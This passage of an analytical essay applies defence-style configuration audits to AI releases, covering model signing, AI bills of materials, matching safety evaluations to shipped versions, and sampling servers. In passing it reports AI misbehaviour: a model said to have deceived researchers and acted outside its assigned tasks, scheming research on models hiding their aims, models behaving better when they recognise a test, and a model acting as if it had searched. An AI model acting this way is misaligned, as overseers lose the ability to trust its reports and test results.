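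OMS accepts several kinds of key, and they don't all prove the same thing. A developer can sign with a self-issued certificate, but the user then needs another way to find out whose certificate it is. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* instead recommends that the training software obtain a certificate tied to the identity of a developer or of the training job, valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, keeps the signature and certificate in a log. A rogue employee who signs a model in the company's name therefore leaves a record, which helps if somebody at the company is watching the log.

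CoSAI recommends signing the model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It also recommends signing again at publication. An auditor with both signatures could check whether the published files are the ones training produced. If the developer quantises or fine-tunes the model in between, it should sign the new version as well.

CoSAI distinguishes three claims that a developer might sign:

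- **Integrity:** this model has this hash.
- **Provenance:** this process made the model from these inputs.
- **Property:** the model has some stated property, such as a particular score on a benchmark.

A valid signature proves who made a claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim can still be false. If Heron's developer signs an invented test score, the signature will still verify. CoSAI answers that users can stop trusting a signer who turns out to have lied. This is a reasonable deterrent, but it depends on someone discovering the lie. CoSAI is less convincing when it suggests that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because a signature on a faulty model seems more likely to help a claimant show who released it.

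Provenance is the hardest of these claims to support for an AI model. For ordinary software, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the records of how a program was built. The producer supplies the record at the lowest level, while at higher levels the build service generates and signs it, which makes forgery harder. A SLSA record could identify Heron's weights by their root hash, but Sigstore still describes trusted provenance for machine learning as a future step.

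The defence auditors' test of regenerating a program won't work for trained weights, because nobody will repeat a training run of several months for an audit, and a repeat would probably give slightly different weights. The test is still practical for the steps after training. If the developer keeps the original weights and the exact quantisation program, and the program gives the same result every time, an auditor could run it again and check whether the hashes match.

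### Bills of materials for models

Security engineers already use a document much like the manifest. A *software bill of materials*, or SBOM, is an inventory of the components in a program. A company can use it to check quickly whether a program contains a component with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation format, has an optional AI profile with fields for the type of model, its field of application, its limitations and the energy it uses. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* require only that each AI package have exactly one declared licence and exactly one concluded licence. A record could satisfy both rules and still be of little use to an auditor who needs to know which weights it describes.

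CycloneDX is closer to what a configuration audit needs. A developer can list each file in a model's repository as a component, declare whether the list is complete, and include tokenizers and prompt templates. Models often lack ordinary version numbers, so the guide uses the *commit hash*, a value that the version-control system assigns to each saved change. The developer can also describe the training set-up in a separate bill of materials and link the two.

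The guide's example of a training set-up gives the version of the NCCL library as 2.19.3 in one field and 2.29.2 in the next two. The mistake is harmless because the model is invented, but this kind of error in a real manifest would make a physical audit fail. A developer should generate its manifest from the files in use, because people make mistakes when they type version numbers.

### Official guidance and current adoption

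The official guidance *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) recommends that organisations make hashes and encrypted copies of each release of both the model and the system. They should keep the copies in a tamper-proof place and store the hashes or the encryption keys separately in a secure vault. It also recommends version control for parameters, configurations and tests. An organisation that did all this would have most of what it needs for an as-deployed baseline.

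In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. The list includes a hash of the model and the name of the hash algorithm. It covers several of Heron's other items by description: the type of tokenizer, the input and output filters, and the software that runs the system. It has no separate element for the system prompt, chat template, sampling settings or numerical precision. A developer could fit these under broader headings, and the group calls its list open to refinement. But a developer that follows the examples closely could leave out some of the parts that change most often.

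CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partner organisations, applies to all software. It makes component hashes a minimum element, which they were not in the 2021 version. It also lets authors leave out files that aren't code, though they may include configuration files that affect security. A system prompt is plain English, so a developer could argue for including it or leaving it out. The document also says that authors should state whether missing information is unknown or withheld, which is a more useful rule for AI manifests. If Heron's manifest read "system prompt: withheld", the auditor would at least know what to ask for.

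The US standards agency NIST published a draft of *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) in July 2026. The draft requires enough information for a reader to tell whether a given model is the one described, but it makes a cryptographic signature optional. If the model's weights are secret, it's hard to see how a reader could tell this from a name and a date.

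The G7, CISA and NIST documents are all voluntary. CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, but this requirement applies to software products in general.

Companies that distribute models for download have gone furthest in adopting the standard. NVIDIA says in the CoSAI paper that every NVIDIA model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has come with an OMS signature. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, reports that Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting it too. These signatures let a hosting company confirm that it started from the publisher's files, but the host's customers can't use them to confirm what it did with those files afterwards.

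When users can reach a model only through a company's own service, they have no files to check, and the companies that Abraham and Bucknall reviewed published no substitute. Signing could still be useful inside those companies. OpenSSF points out that the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it, so the deploying team has a reason to check what it received.

### Where to draw the boundary

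Before an audit, someone has to decide what counts as the configuration item. For Heron 2, that could be the weights alone or the whole served system.

The weights are the easier choice. They are large, expensive and fixed once training stops, and the same files can run a chatbot, a programming interface and another company's product. A hash of the weights might stay valid for months, so many evaluations can refer to it. Amironesei and Dunietz also argue for a narrow boundary. Their draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters, and leaves out even the filters that developers usually ship with it. They explain that NIST has found no principled basis for including some surrounding components while excluding others. If the definition included the filters, it would be hard to justify leaving out the prompt, and then the tools and the routing.

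This is a fair point about definitions, and the draft deliberately leaves documenting whole systems to later work. But an audit that used the narrow boundary would miss the routing bugs, the Claude Code changes, and the filters Anthropic relied on when it released Fable 5.1.

The reason to hash the whole served system is that users reach all of it, but it changes often. If one hash covers all ten items, correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt changes the hash, just as replacing the weights does. CISA describes a similar problem with cloud software, where developers make changes so often that a new SBOM for each one could overwhelm both the sender and the recipient. It suggests that an automatic interface could help by capturing snapshots. That would deal with delivery, but an auditor would still have a long series of hashes and no way to tell which changes were spelling corrections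 and which were new models.

A layered manifest avoids much of this by using the same tree that covers the weight files. Heron's developer could group the ten items into three branches:

- **Model files:** the weights, tokenizer and chat template, which might change a few times a year.
- **Serving set-up:** the numerical precision, inference software and sampling defaults, which might change every few weeks.
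- **Operating rules:** the system prompt, filters, tool permissions and routing rules, which might change on any day.

Each branch has its own hash, and a root hash covers all three. If someone corrects the system prompt, only the hashes of the operating-rules branch and the root change. An evaluator can then state exactly which system produced a result, and an auditor can see which branch has changed since. Heron's chatbot and its programming interface would have different root hashes but could share the branch for model files. Defence engineers similarly treat both a howitzer and many of its parts as configuration items.

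The layered version seems the best of the three for audits. It contains everything in the whole-system manifest and takes little extra work to produce, because the developer has to hash the parts anyway. However, when a developer introduces a change gradually, different users reach different configurations, so several roots are valid at once and the routing records have to show which user got which configuration. A developer could also advertise a match in the first branch as though the other branches matched too. Finally, a signed manifest is only the developer's statement about its machines, although secure hardware can provide some evidence of what a machine has loaded.

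The separate branches can also make the parts look more independent than they are. Suppose the developer set the threshold of Heron's output filter by testing it on answers from the old weights. If the new weights produce dangerous answers with different wording, the filter may miss them, even though its hash is unchanged. So when nine items out of ten match, less than nine-tenths of the safety evidence may still apply.

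## The functional audit: matching evaluation evidence to the release

Once a developer has a manifest for its *release candidate*, the exact version it proposes to ship, an auditor can check whether the safety tests used that version. In the AI version of the defence auditors' matrix, each row would hold a safety claim, and the auditor would fill it in like this:

1. List every safety claim that the decision to release depends on, from the system card and any safety case.
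2. Write down the threshold for each claim, meaning the result that would count against it.
3. Identify the configuration that produced each result, by its manifest hash if it has one. This includes the settings of the test, such as how many attempts the model got.
4. Compare that configuration with the release candidate, item by item.
5. Record every gap as an action item, with an owner and a due date.

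Developers should set the threshold before they see the results, because once they know the score, they can easily find reasons to put the threshold just beyond it.

### Three claims about one release

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has enough detail for an outsider to attempt a functional audit. Fable is the release candidate here because it is the model the public gets. The action items are examples of what an auditor might write.

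| Claim | Threshold | Configuration tested | How Fable differs | Action item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable helps attackers with hacking no more than the older Claude Opus 4.8 does | Opus 4.8's performance | Mythos, safeguards off | Filters screen all traffic, and flagged requests usually go to Opus 4.8 | List the interfaces without this fallback, and show what happens there |
| The model can't replace Anthropic's researchers | 85% on CoBench, a test of diagnosing real faults in Anthropic's systems | Mythos | Same weights, more safeguards | Confirm that the weight hashes match |
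| Safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improve the handling of harmful requests | A better result than without the instructions | Mythos on claude.ai | More filters, and other products have other prompts | Record the prompt's version, and limit the claim to claude.ai |

The evidence for the hacking claim is the least direct, because Anthropic reports no hacking scores for Fable. Anthropic reasons that Fable's performance is nearly identical to Opus 4.8's, because the filters were triggered consistently in every hacking evaluation and Opus 4.8 would have answered instead. That reasoning is sound for the evaluations, but a criminal would word requests to get past the filters, so the claim also needs evidence about how hard they are to evade. Anthropic tested this separately and judged evasion "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

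METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, supplied outside evidence for the claim about researchers. It had access to the model for ten business days and ran three tests, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. An auditor could cite METR's conclusion about the model's ability, but would still have to compare that ability with the threshold.

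The auditor would also want to know which snapshot METR used. Anthropic prints METR's findings with the name Mythos 5.1 in square brackets, which suggests that METR knew the model by another name.

### What can replace the specification

A traffic-light controller comes with a specification and Fable doesn't, but a developer's own documents can fill part of the gap.

The risk thresholds in a developer's safety framework are the most useful standard for a functional audit. Anthropic's framework has two tiers for hacking. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques but still depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new offensive methods. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and says it is getting closer to Tier 2. The framework defines the tiers in words, without numerical cutoffs, so somebody has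 to judge which test results would amount to Tier 2.

Even a numerical result may be inconclusive. Anthropic tested whether a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, one without safeguards, could run a campaign to influence people. The score fell within the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are plausible, and the public gets a version with safeguards. A defence auditor would probably still open an action item and keep it open until someone ran a better test.

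An auditor can also use a published behaviour specification. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude towards the values in a document it calls a constitution, and an auditor could turn passages of it into test cases. But a statement of values rarely specifies an acceptable failure rate. According to the card, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. A reader can't tell from that comparison what rate would have been too high.

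The third substitute is acceptance criteria that the developer applies before letting a model advance. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. According to *Path to Astra*, the company also held back some larger training runs for later versions while it set stricter requirements for the training environment.

One of those later versions, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which had been due in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers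 and acted outside its assigned tasks. People had expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help, so OpenAI gave up something of commercial value by withholding it.

The decision is good evidence that internal criteria can stop a release. But to learn whether the next model passed the same test, outsiders would need to know the passing threshold and which checkpoint failed to meet it.

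In defence, the buyer approves the specification before the audit begins, but an AI developer writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and reaches the verdict. It can also change the tests between releases. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. OpenAI is replacing two of the tests for its "Critical" risk level, according to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. Replacing a test that every new model passes is reasonable because the test is of little use, but the auditor then can't compare one release with the next.

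No specification covers most of what a model does. For example, Anthropic's staff found that Mythos 5.1 often states guesses as facts even when they would be easy to check. Nobody has published a tolerance for this, so an auditor could record it as a comment but would struggle to call it a discrepancy.

### Testing a different version on purpose

Developers sometimes have good reasons to test a version they won't ship. Anthropic switched off the safeguards for its hacking tests to measure what the weights can do. It also gives outside evaluators versions with and without harmlessness training. If a model can't complete an attack with its safeguards off, it's unlikely to complete it with them on, so the results are a cautious estimate of what the released model can do.

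OpenAI adjusts its scores for a similar reason. Its models refuse some questions in tests of dangerous knowledge, and a refusal might hide an ability, so the company counts refusals as successes to get an upper bound. If a model solves 40 problems out of 100 and refuses 15, its score is 55. This is cautious, but no configuration solved 55 problems. A later model that refuses more often could appear more capable, and *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* suggests that this may explain the few large jumps in Astra's results. The audit record should contain both the raw and the adjusted score.

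Earlier checkpoints can also be worth testing. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for *scheming*, or secretly working against their overseers, argues that testing the final checkpoint won't be enough to assess this risk. It wants outside assessors to examine intermediate checkpoints, training environments, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. A model that has learned to hide its aims might pass every test at the end of training, but an earlier checkpoint might still show how it learned to hide them. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo tested "a representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5 alongside earlier ones in April 2026. The word "representative" doesn't make clear whether OpenAI shipped that exact checkpoint.

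An auditor can accept a deliberate difference more easily if the developer knows whether it raises or lowers the result. Removing filters usually raises measured ability, but the effect of testing an earlier checkpoint is harder to predict. Further training often makes a model more capable but can also make it refuse more, so the earlier result may be too low or too high.

### When the versions differ without a good reason

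Two older cases show why outsiders ask which version a score belongs to. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. That score ranked second, but it came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released for download. When LMArena ranked the released version, it came 32nd.

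In the other case, ARC Prize, which runs a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024. The preview scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize measured 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the preview. The computing settings don't match exactly, so it's unclear from the scores how much of the drop came from the change in model.

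OpenAI had been more open about o1, in the card that drew complaints in 2024. *Scope of testing*, a copy of one of the card's sections, names both a near-final checkpoint and the December 5 release. OpenAI described the difference as incremental post-training on the same base model and determined that the earlier results for frontier risks still applied. This resembles the certification that MIL-STD-973 requires when the audited unit differs from the tested one. But sharing a base model is weak evidence that the earlier results still apply, because post-training can change how well a model uses its existing abilities.

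The clearest case from 2026 involves Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested before deployment on two simulated computer networks. One, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a person about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model finished this attack in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed the other network, Cooling Tower. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, and in May its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones and 3 in 10 on Cooling Tower.

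The samples are so small that, if the checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of at least that size would appear more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of a difference, since no model had completed that network before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that the newer checkpoint was the one Anthropic rolled out to its partners. If so, the April figures understated the capabilities of the model those partners received. AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

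The mismatch can also affect only the outside evidence. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) gives results for the final deployed checkpoint unless it notes otherwise, an improvement on the Grok 4 Fast card, which used a near-final checkpoint. But outside evaluators tested Grok 4.20's refusals on an early snapshot. This is likely to recur, because outsiders need access well before a release for their findings to influence it.

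Sometimes the same weights produce very different scores. ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a later set of its puzzles, and at 99% through a new *harness*, the software that connects the model to the test. OpenAI's announcement gave 99.9%. The difference lies in the harness, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out. Both figures may be correct, but an auditor would need to know which harness is closer to what customers use.

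Clear labels prevent some of this confusion. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept the previous version in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its programming agent. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) therefore labels the new version "August" and the previous one "July". A month is less precise than a hash, but it is enough to stop readers from applying the August results to Codex.

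### Government access before release

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

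If officials' reaction to a model can delay or limit its release, it matters whether they saw the version that ships. In thirty days, a developer can do more post-training, change the system prompt or loosen the filters. AISI's two sets of results for Mythos Preview appeared in consecutive months.

A developer could address this with little effort by giving officials a signed manifest with the model and another at release. Officials could compare the root hashes without learning anything secret. If the hashes differed, the developer would have to list the changes and give evidence that the government's findings still applied. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that officials were still withholding details in early November, so outsiders can't tell whether the framework requires anything like this.

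OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and published a separate card for that preview, which readers can compare with the card for the wider release. But different configurations can get similar scores, so comparing the cards is no substitute for comparing the manifests.

### Forecasting behaviour before release

Most safety tests use prompts that researchers chose because they are difficult or dangerous. These tests are good for finding failures but give little idea of how often users will encounter them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a method that OpenAI has developed to estimate that frequency. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had begun using the method in its safety reviews (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026).

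The researchers take real conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a user message. The release candidate then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model grades each reply for the known kinds, using fixed instructions. The share of bad replies becomes the forecast. After the release, the researchers grade real traffic the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

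The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business accounts, the API, Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results mainly describe ordinary chat.

The method correctly predicted whether the rate of a kind of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of the 13.

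Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method beat a forecast of "no change" in 11 of 20 categories, but was no better on the overall score chosen in advance. It did better in the 11 categories where behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that forecast in 8.

The team registered its forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4 came out, and revised them on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made its method look less impressive. This record is more careful than those of most safety evaluations, and a functional auditor could use it directly because each forecast is a numerical claim.

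The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own past conversations with users. The model and the conversations now matched, so any remaining gap came from differences between the simulated and real set-ups. These differences were the main source of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect copy of the production environment would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was sampling software that differed from production's, and they have since fixed it.

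Agents that edit files or send messages are harder to simulate, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For Codex, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge model shown one real and one simulated run picked the simulated run as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulating model lacked those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

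OpenAI later used the method on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks for GPT-6 Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model produced roughly half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the tasks were internal, this result better supports claims about OpenAI's own programming work than about the public's.

The simulation will probably miss very rare failures. If a disaster occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The method also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, but a new ability may change how they use it. Finally, it relies on the grading model to recognise misbehaviour, which often requires reading the candidate's private reasoning.

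Outsiders can use a weaker version based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.8 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. An outside auditor could therefore roughly estimate how often a model misbehaves without seeing private conversations.

### Can tests of the model alone support claims about its deployment?

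A strict view is that an auditor should reject any deployment claim that rests only on tests of the model. Users interact with the whole served system, and they respond to its answers in ways that a fixed list of questions doesn't capture.

Much of the evidence supports the strict view. A different harness raised Astra's score from 63% to 99%, and OpenAI's forecasts were least accurate where the simulated set-up differed from the real one. Even an exact copy of the release candidate can give misleading results, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Matching hashes would not reveal this. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work, it identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from simulated ones.

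But the strict view goes too far for claims that a model lacks an ability. Suppose Heron 2 can't complete a network attack in a hundred attempts with good tools and its filters off. Adding a filter before release won't give it the ability. The result applies to the release as long as the tested set-up was at least as capable as the one users get, which an auditor can check by comparing the two manifests. If the developer later gives Heron 2 a better harness, the result may no longer hold.

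Prompts and filters can raise or lower the rate at which a model misbehaves, so tests on bare weights can't establish the rate users will experience. They can still show, for instance, that a new checkpoint lies more often than the old one under the same conditions. For a claim about how often the released model misbehaves, the auditor should leave the action item open until someone has run the test through the release candidate's own prompt, filters and inference software.

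## The physical audit: comparing what is served with what was approved

Even if every safety claim refers to the exact release candidate, the developer must still copy it onto many machines, often in several countries and on several kinds of chip. Partner companies may run more copies in their own data centres. The physical audit checks whether the copies serving users match the approved manifest.

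For Heron 2, the auditors would list every place that serves the model, pick a sample of running servers, and record what each one has loaded. They would then compare this with the manifest and resolve every difference. Defence auditors inspect one or a few units, but Heron's developer can change thousands of servers in an afternoon. Its auditors therefore need a larger sample and have to repeat the audit.

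### Listing every place that serves the model

The inventory starts with *endpoints*, the network addresses that accept requests for the model. For each one, the auditors record the region, the type of hardware, the company that operates it and the products that depend on it. They should check billing records and network logs as well as the deployment team's list, because a server the team forgot is more likely than most to be out of date.

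An inventory of served models can easily omit partner clouds. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own programming interface on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock cloud service listed it until September 10. An inventory based only on Anthropic's interface would have omitted the model for those 143 days. The chatbot also needs its own line in the inventory, because none of the seven companies in the sample with both a chatbot and a programming interface disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used.

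For openly available models, the list can be long. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes an audit of 104 endpoints for 14 open models, all reached through OpenRouter. The list also goes out of date. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) reports that the hosts offering a model and the quality of their service changed between rounds of measurement, while prices mostly stayed the same. The inventory should therefore include a date and state which endpoints the developer takes responsibility for.

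### Reading a running server

The auditors choose the servers themselves and give the operators no notice, so that nobody can tidy up a server before the inspection.

Hashing the files on a server's disk is easy but can mislead, because the server keeps running the old weights if someone replaces the files without restarting it. It's better for the inference software to log the hash of each file as it loads. For the system prompt, the auditors should capture the complete text that reaches the model, since products often assemble the prompt from several pieces. Filters and routing rules may run on other machines, so the auditors also need to follow a test request along its whole path, which can reveal components that the manifest doesn't list.

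A deliberately altered server could report the approved hashes while running something else. A developer checking for its own mistakes can probably accept this risk, but an outsider who doesn't trust the developer needs stronger evidence, such as a report from secure hardware.

Suppose the auditors of Heron 2 come back with these findings:

| Place | Approved manifest | What the auditors found | Resolution |
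|---|---|---|---|
| One server in Frankfurt | System prompt version 31 | Version 30 | Update the server, and find out why the update failed there |
| A partner cloud | Weights rounded to 8 bits | Weights rounded to 4 bits | The partner restores 8 bits, or the developer tests the 4-bit version and gives it its own manifest |
| All servers with one type of chip | Inference software 3.4 | Release 3.5 | Return to 3.4 until someone has tested 3.5 |
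| Router | Overflow traffic goes to a smaller model | The same | No discrepancy, but check that the smaller model has its own test results |

The Frankfurt server is clearly wrong, so restoring it is enough. For the second and third rows, the developer might prefer the configuration the auditors found. If so, it can change the manifest, but only with evidence that the safety results still hold for that configuration.

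### How many servers to sample

Let $p$ be the share of servers that deviate from the manifest. If the auditors pick $n$ servers at random, the chance that all of them match is $(1-p)^n$. To have at least a 95% chance of finding a deviant server, the auditors need this to be no more than 0.05, which means

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-p)}$$

If 5% of servers deviate, 58 samples leave a 5.1% chance of missing them all and 59 leave a 4.8% chance, so the auditors need 59. The number rises quickly as deviations become rarer:

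| Share of servers that deviate | Samples needed | Samples needed if the check catches only 80% of deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

The middle column assumes that the check never overlooks a deviation. Both columns assume that the inventory is complete, that every server is equally likely to be selected, and that the servers don't change during the audit. The formula also assumes a very large fleet. In a small fleet, the auditors need fewer samples, but they sometimes still have to inspect most of the servers. For example, if two of 200 servers deviate, they would have to inspect 155.

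A sample with no faults does not prove that the whole fleet is free of them. If 100 servers in a fleet of 10,000 have the wrong system prompt, a random sample of 59 will miss all of them 55% of the time. It can also miss a small group of machines entirely. If 2% of Heron's servers use an unusual chip, the sample has a 30% chance of including none of them. Since faults often affect a single type of hardware or a single partner, the auditors should sample each group separately. Three types of chip in four regions make 12 groups, so sampling 59 servers from each requires 708 in total.

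Auditors can also look first where trouble seems likely. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes comparing each host's answers daily with those of all other hosts of the same model, which could help auditors decide where to start. But servers chosen because they look suspicious are not a random sample, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

A developer could use software to compare every server's hashes with the manifest, so it wouldn't need to sample its own fleet for that check. Sampling would still be useful for work that is slow or needs permission, such as tracing requests by hand, inspecting a partner's machines, or checking that the comparison software works.

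### Three faults at Anthropic

The bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 are a good test of what a physical audit can find, because Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes their causes in some detail.

The first bug began on August 5. Anthropic was preparing servers for a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens at once, and its router sent some ordinary requests to them by mistake. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change made it much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The router also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server, so some users were affected heavily. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. The share of misrouted requests was far smaller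 on the partner clouds, with a peak of 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The second bug was a wrong configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From August 25, these servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. It did not affect customers who used Claude through partner clouds.

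The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates the model's code into instructions for a particular chip. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable next tokens, and the bug sometimes made that method drop the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the problem. In late August, Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause of the problem. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the bug from August 26 to September 5. Both dates are about a day later than those in the postmortem.

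A physical audit would have been most likely to catch the second bug, provided that the manifest included the setting that was wrong. It could have missed the first, because the mistake was in which requests each server received, and the servers themselves may have been configured exactly as Anthropic intended. To catch it, the auditors would have had to compare the request logs with the routing rules. The audit would probably have missed the third bug. The servers ran the code that Anthropic had deployed on purpose, so the hashes would have matched an up-to-date manifest, and only a test of the answers could have exposed the fault.

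The sampling formula also shows that the first bug was much harder to find on some platforms than on others. At the early rate of 0.8%, an auditor checking random Sonnet 4 requests against the routing rules would have needed 373 of them for a 95% chance of including a misrouted one. In the worst hour, 18 would have been enough. The auditor would have needed 1,663 requests on Bedrock when misrouting peaked there, and around 750,000 or more on Vertex AI. The corrupted output from Opus lasted about four days, so an audit on one random day each month would have had only about a 13% chance of coinciding with it.

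Anthropic's own evaluations missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company also had no clear way to connect users' complaints with recent infrastructure changes, a connection that status accounting is meant to provide. It responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve the public.

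InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who thought the more basic failing was an "apparent absence of unit tests", meaning small automated tests of single pieces of code. His complaint is reasonable, since a unit test can check whether a function returns the most probable token. However, a simple test might have missed the compiler bug, which came and went depending on which operations ran before it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

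### Similar cases in 2026

The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 raise the question of which baseline auditors should use. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the product's default reasoning effort from high to medium on March 4 to shorten delays, and reversed the change on April 7. On April 16 it added a system prompt instruction limiting final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. It removed the instruction four days later, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

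Anthropic made both changes deliberately, so an audit against the latest approved manifest would have found nothing wrong. Auditors would have seen the changes only by comparing the product with the configuration Anthropic tested at the model's release. A physical audit of an AI service therefore needs both comparisons, the first to find unapproved changes and the second to find approved changes that the original tests don't cover.

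The remaining change, on March 26, contained a bug. Anthropic meant to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after an hour, but the software kept deleting it at every turn, which made Claude forgetful. An internal-only experiment and an unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since said more of its staff will use the exact public build. Auditors should also inspect that build, through an ordinary customer account if possible.

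In February 2026 a user of OpenAI's Codex noticed that it had become slower. The user had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex, but the log excerpt in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) lists the responding model as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. The cause was probably a safety rule, because *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, includes a notice that the company reroutes some users because of cybersecurity checks and plans to add notifications. If so, the router was working as OpenAI intended. An auditor would find no discrepancy if the manifest listed the rule, but the user had no manifest and had to search the logs.

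### What outsiders can compare

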